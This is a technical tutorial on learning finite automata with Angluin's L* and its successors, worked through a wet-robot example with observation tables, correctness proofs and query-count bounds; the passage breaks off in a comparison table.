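# Learning finite automata from behaviour with Angluin's L* and combining them into controllers

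## Automata as descriptions of behaviour

Automata learning means building a finite-state machine from a system's observed behaviour. A finite-state machine, or finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and moves from one to another as it reads symbols. Researchers have learned such machines from bank cards, network protocols, hospital equipment, robots, neural networks and language-model agents. The best-known method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It gives chosen inputs to an unknown system, proposes an automaton that fits the responses, and corrects it when an input shows that the automaton and the system differ. If the automaton is small, a person can read it as a diagram and a computer can check it, and several automata can run side by side as one controller.

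### Words, languages and a wet robot

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a word is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is a set of words. The empty sequence is also a word, usually written ε. When the symbols stand for events, a word is a history of what has happened so far, and a language divides all possible histories into those it contains and those it does not.

An example is a robot whose sensors report three events: w (it gets wet), d (it dries off) and r (it recharges). It must never recharge while wet. The history wdr obeys this rule, but wr breaks it. So does wrd, because drying off afterwards does not undo the mistake. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) introduced a richer version, in which a robot on a grid of coloured tiles must also reach a charging tile and avoid lava.

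A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, reads a word symbol by symbol and at the end accepts or rejects it. In 1959 Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, pictured it as a black box with a typewriter keyboard: someone types in a sequence, presses an "end of question" button, and a light shows yes or no. Inside the box there need only be a table that gives the next state for every state and symbol. Formally, a DFA is a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F) with five parts:

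- Q is the finite set of states.
- Σ is the alphabet.
- δ : Q × Σ → Q is the transition function, which gives the next state.
- q₀ ∈ Q is the initial state.
- F ⊆ Q is the set of accepting states.

The transition function extends to words one symbol at a time, with δ(q, ε) = q and δ(q, ua) = δ(δ(q, u), a) for any word u and symbol a. The DFA accepts u exactly when δ(q₀, u) lies in F. A language is regular if some DFA accepts all of its words and no others.

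The DFA for the wet robot has three states: dry, wet and violated. It starts in dry, and both dry and wet are accepting. From dry, w leads to wet, while d and r lead back to dry. From wet, d leads to dry, w leads back to wet, and r leads to violated. From violated, all three symbols lead back to violated. On the history wdwr, the machine moves from dry to wet, back to dry, to wet again and then to violated, so it rejects.

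Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of memory for this rule, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has recharged while wet, which breaks the rule. Two bits give four combinations, but the DFA has only three states because it no longer matters whether the robot is wet once it has broken the rule, so one state can represent both combinations.

### When two histories share a state

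An automaton stores only its current state, not the history it has read. The Myhill-Nerode theorem shows which histories can lead to the same state. Let L be a language and u and v two histories. A continuation z, which may be empty, distinguishes u from v if exactly one of uz and vz belongs to L. If no continuation does so, u and v are equivalent. The theorem states that L is regular if and only if this relation has finitely many equivalence classes, and that the number of classes is the number of states in the smallest DFA for L. Rabin and Scott prove it as a simplification of a result by Anil Nerode, who published his own version in *Linear automaton transformations* (1958).

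The robot has not broken the rule in either history w or history wd, but adding r to each gives wr, which breaks the rule, and wdr, which does not. A DFA that reached the same state after w and wd would also reach the same state after wr and wdr, so it would classify one of them incorrectly. Two histories therefore need different states if adding the same continuation to both breaks the rule in only one of them.

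After either w or wdw, the robot is wet and has broken nothing, so any continuation has the same outcome after both, and an automaton does not need to distinguish the two. The smallest DFA merges all equivalent words in this way. Its states are the equivalence classes, and the symbol a leads from the class of u to the class of ua. This transition does not depend on which member of the class is chosen, because if a continuation z had different outcomes after ua and va, then az would have different outcomes after u and v, and they would not be in the same class.

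For the wet robot, two continuations are enough to distinguish all inequivalent histories. The empty continuation separates broken histories from unbroken ones, and r separates dry unbroken histories from wet ones. So ε, w and wr need three different states, and every other history is equivalent to one of them. A four-state machine built from the two bits would also be correct, but no continuation would separate its two broken states.

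Some rules have infinitely many classes, so no DFA can represent them. Suppose the robot had to dry off once for every time it got wet before it could recharge. Then n dryings followed by a recharge would be allowed after n soakings but not after n + 1, so the histories w, ww, www and so on would each need their own state. A finite automaton could follow the rule only up to some fixed count.

All the learning methods rest on this theorem because it ties a system's hidden state to behaviour a learner can observe. A learner can find the state wet without looking inside the robot, by trying r after w and after wd and comparing the results. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) describes how L* builds up the equivalence relation from such comparisons, keeping one history for each state it has found and a set of continuations that separate them. The University of Oxford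 lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* call the histories access words and the continuations test words. A finite set of test words can be too small to separate all the states. With the empty continuation alone, for example, dry and wet look the same.

### Rules, policies and models of the environment

A DFA only accepts or rejects its input. A transducer, also called a Mealy machine, emits an output symbol for every input symbol it reads, so it turns an input word into an output word of the same length. D'Souza (2020), in *Model Learning*, defines it by an input alphabet I, an output alphabet O, a set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a transition function δ : Q × I → Q and an output function λ : Q × I → O. It has no accepting states. A Moore machine attaches its outputs to states instead of transitions.

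If the inputs are observations and the outputs are actions, the transducer is a policy that fully specifies what to do next. Its only memory is its current state, so with n states it can retain at most log₂ n bits about the past. Here is a two-state policy for the robot, with a new observation b for a low battery. Each entry gives the action, then the next state.

| State | w (gets wet) | d (dries off) | b (battery low) |
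|---|---|---|---|
| dry | carry on; wet | carry on; dry | go to the charger; dry |
| wet | carry on; wet | carry on; dry | go to the drying mat; wet |

The same observation b leads to different actions in the two states, which would be impossible for a policy that depends only on the current observation.

The three-state DFA, by contrast, is a task automaton, which accepts the histories that fulfil the task but does not specify where to go. Neither machine contains the floor plan, the position of the water or the chance that the wheels slip. Those belong to a model of the environment, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2017) represent as a probabilistic automaton that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

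A learner can try to learn any of the three, but learning one does not give it the others. For example, whether the policy in the table obeys the rule depends on the environment. The policy obeys it when the route to the charger is dry, but if wind blows the robot into water on the way, the policy responds to w by carrying on, and the robot recharges while wet, which breaks the rule.

A common alternative to a task automaton is a numerical reward, a score that the robot tries to maximise. In the 2017 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They removed the water and drying tiles from their grid and inferred a reward from demonstrations by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the score an expert seems to be pursuing. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent maximising that reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they deleted one charging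 tile, the same reward led the agent through the lava. The task had not changed, but the reward was tuned to one map. This is a single constructed case, and they grant that another discount factor could fix it, though someone would have to notice the fault and choose the factor by hand.

Rules are also easier to combine than rewards. If two rules each assign 1 to an allowed history and 0 to a forbidden one, the minimum of the two values is 1 only when the history obeys both. A weighted sum of two rewards has no such guarantee, because the behaviour depends on their relative scales. However, a yes-or-no rule cannot directly express an aim such as "run as fast as possible".

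### Asking questions and using a record

An active learner chooses its own examples and questions a teacher, which is anything that can answer, such as a person, a test rig, a neural network, a log or a language model. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given word belongs to the unknown language or, for a transducer, what output the word produces. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current automaton, the hypothesis, is right. The teacher answers yes or gives a counterexample, a word on which the hypothesis and the unknown system differ. A passive learner has no teacher and works from a fixed set of recorded histories. Leucker, who surveys both kinds of algorithm, calls them online and offline. In *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016) study passive learning of machines with outputs.

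Suppose a log lists r and wdr as allowed and wr as forbidden. The three-state DFA fits this log, but so does a two-state DFA that accepts every word of odd length. A passive learner that prefers the smallest automaton cannot learn the correct one from these three words. An active learner can ask whether ww is allowed. A robot that gets wet twice and never recharges breaks no rule, so the answer is yes, which rules out the two-state DFA because it rejects words of even length.

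Edward F. Moore posed the learning problem in 1956, gave an exponential procedure for it and proved that any procedure for it must be exponential. As Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues recount in *L*LM* (2024), E. Mark Gold showed that any finite set of labelled words fits infinitely many DFAs (1967) and that finding one with the fewest states is NP-hard (1978), so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time on every record. Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner with both membership and equivalence queries can find the smallest DFA in time polynomial in its number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Her result assumes a teacher who can answer both kinds of query, but one who can answer equivalence queries is often hard to find.

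Real tasks often mix the two settings. In the grid world of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues from 2024, someone describes the robot's task in English as avoiding lava and reaching a charger, but forgets to mention drying off. The learner also has a few demonstrations, which are recorded runs of an expert trying to fulfil the task. At each step, wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32. In one demonstration the wind pushes the robot off course, and the robot then detours over a drying tile before it recharges, which suggests the missing rule. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) treats the same situation as a search for the DFA that best explains the expert's behaviour. In the 2024 experiments, neither the English description nor the demonstrations alone were enough to recover the correct DFA consistently.

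### Reading, checking and editing an automaton

A small automaton is easy to inspect because its table contains its whole behaviour. The table also allows exact checks. Rabin and Scott proved that a DFA that accepts at least one word accepts one with fewer symbols than the DFA has states. They also proved that if two DFAs accept different sets of words, they disagree on some word shorter than the product of their numbers of states. Trying all 9,841 words of up to eight symbols is therefore enough to compare two three-state automata over {w, d, r}. A program can compare them faster by running both together and following the pairs of states they reach, of which there are at most nine.

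A recurrent neural network trained on the same task stores its memory as a vector of real numbers. It may well behave correctly, but it has no short list of states to check, so these bounds give no practical way to verify it. Correcting it is also less direct, since changing one weight can alter its response to many unrelated histories. In the robot's policy, the fault with the wind is one wrong entry, and the action on w in state dry should be "go to the drying mat". D'Souza writes such a machine as a short loop that reads an input, looks up the current state, emits an output and sets the next state, so correcting the fault means changing one line.

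*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) describes this kind of inspection on the wet-robot task. The method learns a probabilistic automaton, which is a DFA with probabilities, by merging states that look alike. A parameter α influences how much it merges. In the learned diagram, a designer can follow the branch on which the robot gets wet and see that the robot always visits the drying carpet before the charger. If α is too high, some merges can permit unsafe behaviour. The diagram helps the designer tune α. The designer can also add a handwritten safety rule, which bans lava and bans charging after water until the robot has crossed the carpet or spent a set number of steps on empty tiles. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) keeps the diagrams small in another way, by learning the task as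 several DFAs instead of one.

Such checks apply to the automaton, so their results hold for the robot only as far as the automaton matches its behaviour. They also cover only the events in the alphabet. Someone chose beforehand to record only w, d and r, so no automaton learned from these events can represent a hazard outside that list, such as a damaged charging cable.

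## How L* builds an automaton from queries

L* can find the three-state DFA for the wet robot with 17 membership queries and two equivalence queries. The learner stores the answers to the membership queries in an observation table, with histories as rows and continuations as columns. Histories with identical rows become one state of the hypothesis automaton. After receiving a counterexample, the learner extends the table until it has at least one more distinct row, and then proposes a larger automaton.

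### The two queries

The learner knows the alphabet Σ but not the language L, and it asks a teacher membership and equivalence queries. Angluin calls a teacher who answers both kinds correctly a minimally adequate teacher. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies several other kinds of query, such as subset and disjointness queries, but L* needs only membership and equivalence queries.

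All minimally adequate teachers give the same answer to a membership query. Easwaran (2005) points out in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification* that they can differ in their counterexamples, because a wrong hypothesis usually has many. L* works with any counterexample, though long ones make it slower. It also requires that the system can be reset to its start state before each query. For a robot, someone has to restore its starting position and condition before every test. Rivest and Schapire later removed this requirement with homing sequences, which are inputs whose outputs reveal the state the system has reached.

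Wissmann (2026) proves in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* that no learner can always succeed with polynomially many queries if the teacher answers equivalence queries with yes or no but gives no counterexamples. Suppose that L contains a single word of 20 symbols over a two-symbol alphabet. A DFA with 22 states accepts L, but there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates for the word. A hostile teacher can answer no to every query and rule out at most one candidate each time. A membership query rules out only the queried word. If a proposed DFA accepts at least one 20-symbol word, the teacher rules out one that it accepts. Because the DFA accepts that word, it is wrong for every remaining candidate. With counterexamples, the learner could propose a DFA that accepts nothing, and the teacher would have to reveal the word.

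### The observation table

An observation table has three parts, (S, E, T):

- S is a finite set of histories. If it contains a word, it also contains every prefix of that word.
- E is a finite set of continuations. If it contains a word, it also contains every suffix of that word.
- T gives the answers. For a history s and a continuation e, T(s·e) is 1 if the word s·e belongs to L and 0 if it does not.

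The table has a row for every word in S and every word in S·Σ, the set of words formed by appending one symbol to a word in S. The words in S represent states, and those in S·Σ show where the transitions lead. Words with different rows need different states, but words with the same row may get different rows when E grows.

The learner can build a hypothesis once the table has two properties. The first is that the table is closed, meaning that the row of every word in S·Σ is also the row of some word in S. If the table is not closed, some transition leads to a row that is not yet a state, and the learner adds the word with that row to S.

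The table is consistent if, whenever two words s₁ and s₂ in S have the same row, row(s₁·a) = row(s₂·a) for every symbol a. If this fails for some a, a single state would need two different successors on a. The learner then finds a continuation e in E for which T(s₁·a·e) and T(s₂·a·e) differ, and adds a·e to E as a new column, which gives s₁ and s₂ different rows.

A closed and consistent table gives the following DFA:

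- The states are the distinct rows of words in S.
- The initial state is row(ε).
- The transition function is δ(row(s), a) = row(s·a).
- A state row(s) is accepting if T(s) = 1.

If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it to S along with all its prefixes. The whole algorithm, close to the form in *Learning Automata* (2024), is:

```
S ← {ε};  E ← {ε}
fill the table with membership queries
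repeat
    while the table is not closed or not consistent
        if some t in S·Σ has a row that no word in S has
            S ← S ∪ {t}
        else
            find s1, s2 in S, a in Σ and e in E with
                row(s1) = row(s2) and T(s1·a·e) ≠ T(s2·a·e)
            E ← E ∪ {a·e}
        fill the new cells with membership queries
    build the hypothesis H from the table
    ask an equivalence query for H
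    if the answer is a counterexample c
        S ← S ∪ {c and all its prefixes}
        fill the new cells with membership queries
until the answer is yes
return H
```

The order of the two repairs does not affect correctness. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) repairs inconsistencies first.

### The wet robot by hand

Here Σ is {w, d, r} and L is the set of histories that obey the wet-robot rule. At the start, S and E each contain only the empty word ε. The learner queries ε, w, d and r, and all four obey the rule.

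| | ε |
|---|---|
| **S:** ε | 1 |
| **S·Σ:** w | 1 |
| d | 1 |
| r | 1 |

Every row is 1, so the table is closed, and it is consistent because S has only one word. The hypothesis has one state, which is accepting, and all three symbols lead back to it. It therefore accepts every history, including those in which the robot recharges while wet. The learner asks its first equivalence query, and the teacher returns the counterexample wr, which the rule forbids.

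The prefixes of wr are ε, w and wr, so S becomes {ε, w, wr}. The learner asks about six new words: wr, ww, wd, wrw, wrd and wrr. (It could copy the answer for wr from the counterexample, but the usual count includes it.)

| | ε |
|---|---|
| **S:** ε | 1 |
| w | 1 |
| wr | 0 |
| **S·Σ:** d | 1 |
| r | 1 |
| ww | 1 |
| wd | 1 |
| wrw | 0 |
| wrd | 0 |
| wrr | 0 |

The words w and wr also belong to S·Σ, but each needs only one row. The table is closed, since the rows 1 and 0 both occur in the upper part. It is not consistent, because the histories ε and w have the same row, but appending r to them gives r, with row 1, and wr, with row 0. The learner therefore adds r to E as a second column.

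Three of the ten new cells need no query because the table already contains the answers for r, wr and wrr. The learner asks about the other seven words, which are dr, rr, wwr, wdr, wrwr, wrdr and wrrr.

| | ε | r |
|---|---|---|
| **S:** ε | 1 | 1 |
| w | 1 | 0 |
| wr | 0 | 0 |
| **S·Σ:** d | 1 | 1 |
| r | 1 | 1 |
| ww | 1 | 0 |
| wd | 1 | 1 |
| wrw | 0 | 0 |
| wrd | 0 | 0 |
| wrr | 0 | 0 |

The three words in S now have three different rows, so the table is consistent. Every row in the lower part matches one of these rows, so the table is also closed. The rows 11, 10 and 00 are the states dry, wet and violated. The table also gives the transitions. For example, wd has row 11, so d leads from wet to dry, and wr has row 00, so r leads from wet to violated. The second hypothesis is the correct DFA, so the teacher answers yes.

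The learner has asked 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 membership queries and two equivalence queries. It never had to repair a table that was not closed, but it would have if E had contained r from the start. In the first table, w would then have had row 10, which no word in S had. The learner would have added w to S, then found row 00 at wr and added wr too. It would have reached the same final table after the same 17 membership queries, with a single equivalence query and no counterexample. Guessing a useful continuation in advance can therefore save equivalence queries.

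### Why it ends with the smallest DFA

Let n be the number of states in the smallest DFA for L. The table has at most n distinct rows, because histories that lead to the same state of that DFA have the same row. The University of Oxford notes use this argument to bound the number of access words.

The proof also needs the hypothesis to agree with every entry in the table. The first step is to show, by induction on the length of s, that the hypothesis reaches the state row(s) after reading any history s in the table. The start state is row(ε) by definition. A longer history has the form s′·a, where s′ is in S because S contains all prefixes of its words. The hypothesis reaches row(s′) after reading s′, and the symbol a then takes it to row(s′·a).

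A second induction, on the length of the continuation e, shows that the hypothesis accepts s·e exactly when T(s·e) = 1. If e is empty, this follows from the choice of accepting states. Otherwise e = a·e′, and e′ is in E because E contains all suffixes of its words. Because the table is closed, some s₁ in S has the same row as s. The hypothesis reaches the same state after s and s₁, so it accepts both s·a·e′ and s₁·a·e′ or rejects both. By induction, it agrees with the table on s₁·a·e′, because s₁·a is in S·Σ and e′ is shorter than e. The rows of s and s₁ are equal, so the table has the same entry for s·e and s₁·e, and the hypothesis also agrees with the table on s·e.

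Any other DFA that agrees with the table has at least as many states as the hypothesis, because histories with different rows must lead to different states in it. If it has exactly as many, each of its states corresponds to one row, and its initial state, transitions and accepting states must match those of the hypothesis, so the two machines differ at most in the names of their states. Any DFA that agrees with the table but accepts a different language must therefore have more states than the hypothesis. This is the central theorem of Angluin's paper.

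L* always terminates. Every repair increases the number of distinct rows in S, which starts at one and cannot exceed n, so the learner makes at most n − 1 repairs in the whole run. After a counterexample and the repairs that follow, the next hypothesis agrees with all the old entries and also classifies the counterexample correctly. It therefore accepts a different language from the previous hypothesis, and by the theorem it has more states. Since no hypothesis can have more than n states, the learner proposes at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses and asks at most n equivalence queries. It stops only when the teacher answers yes, so the final DFA accepts exactly L. This DFA has at most n states, so it is the smallest DFA for L.

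Mascherbauer and Aichernig also prove that adding a counterexample and all its prefixes to the table always makes the table inconsistent. If the table stayed consistent, then by induction on length each prefix of the counterexample would have the row of the state that the old hypothesis reaches on that prefix. This would include the whole counterexample, so its entry in column ε would match the hypothesis's answer, and it would not be a counterexample. In the robot's run, the inconsistency was between ε and w.

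This version of the algorithm fails without the prefixes. If the learner had added only wr to S, the table would have been closed and consistent, with rows 1 and 0 for ε and wr. But w has row 1, so in the hypothesis every symbol leads from the initial state back to itself, and the rejecting state is unreachable. The hypothesis would still accept wr, and the teacher could return the same counterexample forever. Mascherbauer and Aichernig give a similar example, and another for the suffixes, in which the alphabet has one symbol, a, and L contains all words of at least two symbols. With S = {ε} and E = {ε, aa}, the histories ε and a have the same row, 01. The hypothesis has one rejecting state and so rejects aa, although the table contains a 1 for it. If E had also contained the suffix a, the two rows would have differed.

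### The number of queries

The running time depends on the number of states n, the number of symbols k and the length m of the longest counterexample. In *Angluin’s algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton*, Reid and Cao (2023) derive the limit on membership queries from the size of the table.

E starts with one word and gains one each time the table is inconsistent, which happens at most n − 1 times. It therefore has at most n words. S also starts with one word. It gains at most n − 1 words through repairs to tables that are not closed, and each of the n − 1 possible counterexamples adds at most m more. S therefore has at most n + m(n − 1) words. Each of them accounts for k + 1 rows, one for the word itself and one for each of its extensions. The number of cells, and so of membership queries, is at most

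(k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n.

For a fixed alphabet, this grows in proportion to mn². Each word has at most m + 2n − 1 symbols.

For the wet robot, k = 3, n = 3 and m = 2, so the limit is 4 · 7 · 3 = 84, about five times the 17 queries in the run. S had three words instead of seven and E had two instead of three, which reduces 84 to 24. The formula also counts w and wr twice, once in S and once in S·Σ, and removing these duplicates leaves 20 cells. The words r, wr and wrr each fill two cells, so only 17 queries are needed.

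No run can reach 84, because S and E cannot both grow to their limits. A run makes at most n − 1 repairs of the two kinds combined, and every counterexample requires at least one new column. These facts lower the limit to (k + 1)(1 + m(n − 1))n, which is 60 for the robot.

The length of the counterexample has a larger effect. Suppose that, instead of wr, the teacher returns a history of 100 symbols in which the robot dries off 98 times, gets wet and recharges. The learner adds all prefixes of this history to S, which then has 101 words. It finds the same inconsistency, adds the same column and ends with the same three-state DFA, but it has asked 507 membership queries. Almost all of them concern histories in which a dry robot dries off again. Later variants avoid most of this work by using binary search to find the informative part of a counterexample.

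### Learning a transducer

A transducer has no accepting states, so the learner asks output queries, which return the last output symbol that a word produces, and records the answers in the table's cells. *Efficient Inference of Mealy Machines* (van Heerdt, 2014) adapts the Myhill-Nerode classes in the same way, treating two histories as equivalent if every non-empty continuation produces the same last output after both. A transducer emits nothing until it reads a symbol, so the continuation must be non-empty and the table has no ε column. The table usually starts with one column for each input symbol, so that it contains the output of every transition.

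The robot's two-state policy from the previous section has the inputs w, d and b, where b means the battery is low. The learner starts with S = {ε} and columns w, d and b. The row for history w differs from the row for ε in column b, because a wet robot goes to the drying mat and a dry one to the charger. The table is therefore not closed, and the learner adds w to S.

| | w | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|
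| **S:** ε | carry on | carry on | charger |
| w | carry on | carry on | mat |
| **S·Σ:** d | carry on | carry on | charger |
| b | carry on | carry on | charger |
| ww | carry on | carry on | mat |
| wd | carry on | carry on | charger |
| wb | carry on | carry on | mat |

The table is now closed and consistent. Its two distinct rows are the states dry and wet. The upper rows give the actions, and the rows of the extended histories give the next states. The learner has asked 21 output queries, one for each cell, and a single equivalence query confirms the policy.

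On a real robot, one run shows the action after every observation, so the teacher can return the whole output word instead of only the last symbol. The nine two-symbol words would then fill the first 12 cells, and nine three-symbol words would fill the other nine, for 18 queries in total. Wissmann proves that any learner that works with only last symbols also works with whole output words, within the same limit on queries.

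van Heerdt starts with no columns at all, following a suggestion by Steffen and colleagues that the usual columns collect more data than necessary. The hypothesis then needs separate output queries for its transitions. The table also has to satisfy a further condition, called output-consistency: if two histories in S have the same row, the next input must produce the same output after both.

The robot's rows are all empty at first and therefore equal, so the hypothesis has one state, in which b always leads to the charger. The teacher returns the counterexample wb. Input b produces different outputs after ε and after w, so the learner adds b as its only column and obtains the correct policy. This takes 16 output queries and two equivalence queries, which is five fewer output queries than with the usual start but one more equivalence query. Which method takes less work therefore depends on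 how hard it is to check a hypothesis. In *Inferring Mealy Machines*, Shahbaz and Groz (2009) also reduce the worst-case complexity of learning transducers, and they report that experiments on a large set of machines confirm the gain.

### Machine-checked proofs

For almost forty years the correctness proof of L* existed only on paper, separate from the programs people ran. In November 2026 Mascherbauer and Aichernig published an implementation in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Their theorems are about the code that runs, so if an error in the code violated a theorem, the proof of that theorem would fail. The L* part has about 2,400 lines, roughly three quarters of them proofs. An AI coding agent wrote some of the later proofs, and Lean checked all of them.

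Angluin's definition of the teacher combines two assumptions that can be separated. A teacher is sound if all its counterexamples are genuine, and complete if it answers yes only to correct hypotheses. If the unknown language is regular and its smallest DFA has n states, a sound teacher guarantees that L* terminates with a result of at most n states. The result is certain to be correct only if the teacher is also complete, at least for hypotheses with up to n states.

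Suppose the wet robot's teacher is sound but incomplete, and answers yes to the first hypothesis. L* then stops with a one-state DFA that agrees with all four membership queries and has fewer states than the correct DFA. All the guarantees for a sound teacher still hold, but the DFA allows the robot to recharge while wet.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig built a teacher of this kind, which answers each equivalence query by testing 500 random words of ten symbols. They used it to learn the language of words with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, the example in Angluin's paper. The teacher returned the counterexamples bb and bab, and L* produced a four-state DFA. Random tests alone could not prove this DFA correct, but Mascherbauer and Aichernig already had a four-state DFA for the language and used their uniqueness theorem to show that the two were the same. For an unknown system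 there is no such DFA to compare against, and checking a hypothesis is a separate problem.

The Lean proof does not cover the number of queries. Wissmann proves such limits in Agda, another proof assistant, but for L#, a successor of L* from 2022 that stores its answers in a tree. Suverkropp, in *Towards a Formalization of Lsharp in Coq*, had earlier begun to formalise the same algorithm. For a transducer with n states and k input symbols, and counterexamples of at most m symbols, L# needs at most

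(k + 1) · n · (n + 1) + (n + 1) · ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

queries of both kinds together. With three states, three inputs and counterexamples of up to 100 symbols, this is 77. The formula for L* gives 2,436 membership queries for a DFA with the same numbers, mainly because it grows in proportion to m and not to its logarithm.

A formal proof of such a limit has to account for the learner not knowing n. Wissmann therefore considers every machine compatible with the answers so far and proves that the number of queries already asked is always below the limit for each of them. This also covers a hostile teacher who makes up the answers during the run instead of choosing a machine in advance. Wissmann leaves L* to future work, so the limit for L*, (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1))n, has still been proved only on paper.

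## Variants that ask fewer questions

When the wet robot's teacher returned a history of 100 symbols instead of wr, the number of membership queries rose from 17 to 507, and almost none of the extra queries helped the learner. Later algorithms use the same two kinds of query but avoid waste such as irrelevant prefixes of counterexamples, tests whose results cannot matter, and continuations that are longer than necessary. Prior knowledge of the system can reduce the number of queries further.

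### Finding the useful part of a counterexample

L* adds a counterexample and all its prefixes to the table. *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) introduced a learner that instead adds only one continuation, which it finds by binary search. Easwaran explains the method in detail. The learner keeps exactly one history in S for each state it has found, called the state's access word. Let z be a counterexample with m symbols. For any i from 0 to m, the learner can run the hypothesis on the first i symbols of z, replace those symbols with the access word of the state it reaches, and ask whether the resulting word belongs to L.

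When i = 0, the word is z, so the answer is the correct one for z. When i = m, only an access word is left, and its answer is the hypothesis's answer for z. These answers differ because z is a counterexample, so the answer must change between some i and i + 1. Binary search finds such an i with at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ queries. The learner needs the continuation that follows the first i + 1 symbols of z, because it separates two histories that the hypothesis sends to the same state.

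The wet robot's first hypothesis has one state, with access word ε. For the counterexample wr, the three possible queries are:

| i | Replacement | Word queried | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | wr | no |
| 1 | w becomes ε | r | yes |
| 2 | wr becomes ε | ε | yes |

The answer changes when ε replaces w, so the remaining symbol r separates w from ε. The learner adds r as a column, and closing the table then adds w and wr as states.

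This run still takes 17 membership queries, because wr has no irrelevant part. With the 100-symbol counterexample, which ends in wr, the search tries suffixes of 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1 symbols and again finds r. The last two suffixes, wr and r, are already among the 17 words, so the search adds five queries and the whole run takes 22 membership queries instead of 507.

The words in S always have different rows, so the table is never inconsistent. It has at most kn + 1 rows and n columns, which limits the number of membership queries to

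n(kn + 1) + (n − 1)⌈log₂ m⌉.

The set E no longer contains every suffix of its words. Easwaran argues that the hypothesis still agrees with the table, but Mascherbauer and Aichernig's example with the word aa is an exception. When the hypothesis and the table disagree on a word, the learner can use that word as its next counterexample without another equivalence query. Each round of processing adds at least one state, so the limit still holds.

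### Replacing the table with a tree

A table combines every history with every continuation, even when one answer is enough. Once the robot has recharged while wet, for example, there is no point in asking what happens if it recharges again. In 1994 Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a discrimination tree, which has a continuation at each inner node and a state at each leaf. The tree for the wet robot is:

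```
ε: is the history allowed?
    no  → violated
    yes → r: is it still allowed after a recharge?
              no  → wet
              yes → dry
```

To find the state for a history, the learner starts at the top and asks one membership query per node. The history wrd takes one query and ends at violated. The history wd takes two, wd and wdr, and ends at dry. If the learner finds the continuation r by binary search and builds this tree, it needs 14 membership queries instead of 17, because it never asks about wrwr, wrdr or wrrr. With 100 states the difference can be much larger, since a table may have 100 columns while a balanced tree needs only about seven queries per history. In the worst case the tree is a single long chain and saves few queries.

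Kearns and Vazirani's own algorithm does not use binary search on counterexamples. *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems* (2017) gives it an upper bound of n²(nk + m) membership queries, which it describes as very loose. The bound covers n hypotheses, and for each one the learner may have to pass nk transitions and m prefixes of a counterexample through a chain of n nodes. On the verification problems in that paper, the algorithm usually needed far fewer membership queries than Rivest and Schapire's, but a few more equivalence queries.

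Binary search can also return a continuation much longer than necessary. Suppose the teacher's counterexample is wr followed by 98 dryings. The search finds r followed by 98 dryings, which separates dry from wet, but r alone would do the same. Every later test with this continuation takes 98 unnecessary steps, which matters on a physical robot.

The TTT algorithm (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) treats such a continuation as temporary. If a continuation v in the tree already separates the states that two histories reach after one more symbol a, then av separates the two histories. For the robot, ε separates r from wr, so r separates ε from w, and TTT replaces the 99-symbol continuation with r. These replacements can take extra queries, but they make later queries shorter.

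### Keeping states apart

Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, introduced L#, which stores all the outputs it has seen in an observation tree instead of using a table or discrimination tree. Each path from the root is an input word, and each edge carries the output. Two nodes are apart if the same inputs have produced different outputs from them, in which case they must be different states of the unknown transducer. Otherwise they may be the same state, or the learner may not have tested them enough to tell.

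The learner keeps a basis of nodes that are all apart from one another, each of which represents a known state. The frontier consists of the nodes one step outside the basis. L# has four rules:

- If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it is a new state and joins the basis.
- If a basis node has no edge for some input, the learner tries that input.
- If a frontier node could still match two basis nodes, the learner runs a sequence that separates those two from the frontier node. The outputs can agree with at most one of them, so at least one candidate drops out.
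- When no other rule applies, the learner redirects each frontier edge to the matching basis node and asks an equivalence query.

The robot's two-state policy has inputs w, d and b, where b means a low battery. The learner first tries each input and builds a one-state hypothesis that always sends the robot to the charger on b. The teacher returns the counterexample wb, on which the robot goes to the drying mat. This shows that the node after w is apart from the root, so it joins the basis. The learner then tries ww and wd, and runs b from each of the five frontier nodes to see whether the robot goes to the charger or the mat. In total, it uses 10 output queries and two equivalence queries. The table in the previous section took 18 queries for whole output words, but only one equivalence query because it started with a column for every input.

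L# also uses binary search on long counterexamples. Each query in the rules adds an edge or rules out a candidate, so none is redundant. Vaandrager and colleagues describe the algorithm for transducers, and Sanders's *The Lsharp Algorithm for Deterministic Finite Automata* covers the version for DFAs.

The learner can save further queries by choosing each input based on the previous output. Frohme (2019), in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, developed this idea to reduce system resets. In an example from Vaandrager and colleagues, a frontier node may match any of five states. The learner sends input a. One of the three possible outputs identifies the state, and each of the other two leaves two candidates, which one more input separates. This takes a single query, whereas fixed sequences would need at least two.

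### Limits and measured counts

The table below compares the limits for a system with 100 states, 10 input symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols.

| Algorithm | Limit on membership or output queries | n = 100, k = 10, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| L* | (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1))n | 109,010,000 |
| Kearns and Vazirani | n²(nk + m) | 20,000,000 |
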